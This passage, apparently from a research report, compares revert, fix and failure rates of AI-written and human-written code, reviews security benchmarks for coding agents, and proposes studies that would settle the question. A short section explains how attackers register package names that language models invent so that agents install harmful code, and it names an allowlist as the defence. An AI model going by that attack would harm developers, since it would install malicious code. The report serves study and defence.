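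Programmers undid AI-generated changes slightly less often than human-written ones. But AI-generated changes failed to build 1.3 times as often, and reviewers raised 1.9 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before release. The low rate of undone changes therefore applies to code that had passed demanding review, and may not hold at companies that skip it. The typical AI-generated change was also much longer, 89 lines compared with 33, so more failures per change could be expected.

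Some problems appeared as rising resource use rather than as failures. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. The AI-generated code contained about twice as many loops and called the company's optimized libraries less often.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared how often changes made by five coding agents and by people in open-source projects in the first half of 2025 were fixed within 30 days. People and a language model checked whether each apparent fix corrected the earlier change. They confirmed fixes for 3.68% of agent changes and 2.34% of human ones. The gap remained when changes were compared only within the same project. About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent, so part of the gap may reflect how easily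 an agent can produce a follow-up.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared revert rates for three AI tools with those for human changes in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) did the same for five tools over 90 days. The table gives the AI revert rate divided by the human one, so a figure below 1 means that AI-written changes were reverted less often.

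| Study | What it counted | AI rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Reverts | about 0.9 |
| Tran and colleagues | Failed builds | about 1.3 |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fixes within 30 days | 1.6 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverts, Aider | 0.2 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverts, Claude Code | 0.7 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverts, OpenHands | 1.3 |
| Kraishan | Reverts, Codex | 0.5 |
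| Kraishan | Reverts, Devin | 1.3 |

Kraishan found no clear difference from human code for the other three agents. Kraishan's figures deserve the least weight in the table. Kraishan counted reverts by looking for revert messages on the file that each change had altered most, so the count may include reverts of other people's changes to that file. That could explain why Kraishan's human revert rate is 11.5%, while Khosravani and Mockus found rates between 0.9% and 1.6%. Most of the agent changes also came from projects that supplied no human changes for comparison.

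All the open-source studies have two further problems. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may keep the hardest for themselves. Much AI-written code also carries no label. When Khosravani and Mockus searched for changes made with Claude Code, they found only 3.3% of the eventual total through the tool's own account. Unlabelled AI code is counted as human-written, which makes AI and human code look more alike.

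Woodruff cites a far worse estimate for AI from Faros AI, which studied about 22,000 developers and found that incidents per pull request rose by 243%, more than tripling, on teams that used AI heavily. But this estimate compares teams, and a team that adopts AI may also be growing quickly or moving to larger pull requests. Studies that identify who wrote each change are better evidence. The fault rates they found for AI depend on the tool and the measure, and are mostly within a factor of two of the human rate.

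### Code that works but is not secure

Counts of reverts and fixes can miss security faults, because a vulnerable program may work normally until someone attacks it. Suppose a program that unpacks archives into a folder handles every ordinary archive correctly. An attacker then sends an archive containing a file named "../../settings", where each pair of dots means "go up one folder". If the program doesn't check for this, it overwrites a file elsewhere on the computer.

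In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on security-sensitive tasks and found that about 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable. The figure is mainly of historical interest because Copilot completed short passages of code at the time. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested larger pieces of work. In BaxBench, models build web applications, which are then attacked with exploits written by experts. In SusVibes, coding agents add features to existing projects, each of which a human developer first wrote insecurely and later repaired (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025).

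The newest results come from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and removed the code around each one. Agents had to replace a function, a whole file, or a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

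Six leading agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, but it was only 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. At least two thirds of each agent's working programs failed the security tests. Taking more steps didn't make an agent's code safer, and agents almost never prevented faults that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may open which records.

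The benchmark establishes that a pass on functional tests is very weak evidence of security. The rates do not show that AI systems write less secure code than people, because every task comes from a place where the original code was vulnerable and would itself have scored zero. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases. On ordinary code, the share of vulnerable programs would probably be much lower.

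Agents can also copy faults that are already in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The researchers prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere contained a safety check, such as a test that the program isn't reading past the end of its memory, and one where that check was missing. The task was identical in both, but the share of secure answers was on average 35 percentage points lower when the check was missing. When agents built new web applications next to existing ones, the share of correct and secure results was only about three points lower if the existing applications were insecure.

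When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the fault in 70% of cases. A separate security review could catch many of these faults, though its value would depend on how often it raised false alarms. Telling the agents to be careful about security helped but did not solve the problem.

AI compares more favourably with humans when published code is scanned for simple patterns. Kraishan scanned changes for warning signs such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agent changes and 4.6% of human ones. But this kind of scan can't detect a missing check, the fault that agents copied in the C and C++ projects.

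Another risk is that language models sometimes make up plausible names for software packages that don't exist. Programs routinely download ready-made code by name from public libraries, so an attacker who notices that models tend to invent the same name can register it and upload harmful code. The next developer or agent to follow the model's suggestion then installs it. If the package also does what its name suggests, all the functional tests will pass. Companies can block this attack by letting agents install only packages from an approved list.

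### Benefits and repairs

The case for accepting some extra faults is that AI systems produce more software and can also repair it. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports a May 2026 survey by METR in which 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But people judge their own productivity poorly, and records of what teams delivered are less impressive. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, analysed 28 million runs. Overall activity rose 59%, but activity on the main version of the code, from which teams usually release, fell 7% for the median team. In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said they released software no faster than before.

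The gains from discovered algorithms are better documented, because companies such as Google measured them directly in use.

AI systems also find faults in code that people wrote, as a Claude agent did in Lean's runtime. Their success depends heavily on the test. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of first attempts and solved 79% of tasks within four. In *SecProbe* (2026), agents had to find and repair vulnerabilities, and none fully succeeded on more than 30% of 353 tasks. Their average scores reached 76 out of 100, so many repairs were nearly complete. An incomplete repair can leave code open to attack, but the original code was vulnerable too, so an agent that fixes even a quarter of such faults makes a project safer if its other changes do no harm.

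### Data that would settle the question

To compare AI-written code with the code it replaces, researchers need to know how many changes AI wrote as well as how many failures those changes caused. If AI wrote a share *s* of all changes, and they caused a share *f* of all incidents, then AI-written changes cause incidents

$$\frac{f/s}{(1-f)/(1-s)}$$

times as often as human-written ones. Suppose they caused 70% of incidents. If AI wrote 60% of the changes, they failed about 1.6 times as often as human changes, but if AI wrote 80%, they failed only 0.6 times as often. News that AI-written code was behind most of a company's outages would therefore mean little on its own.

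A company whose editing tools record authorship could calculate this ratio if it traced each incident to the change that caused it. It should follow changes for at least a year, because a 30-day study would have missed Microsoft's bug, which stayed hidden for more than three months. Reports on major outages could also state who or what wrote the faulty lines and who reviewed them.

The ratio would still be misleading if people gave AI the easier work. The company could take tasks suitable for either an agent or a programmer, assign them at random, and review both groups' work in the same way. It should count incidents per task, because an agent may split a job into more changes or write more lines. If one in 1,000 of the programmers' tasks caused a serious incident, the company would need about 23,500 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice as high for agents.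 A company that makes millions of changes a year could run a trial of that size.

Security flaws would need a separate count, since a vulnerable program may go years without being attacked. Hired attackers could examine a random sample from both groups without knowing which group each program came from. The comparison is easier for discovered algorithms, because a company can keep the old program on a random half of its machines for several months and compare the two halves' failures, running costs and results.
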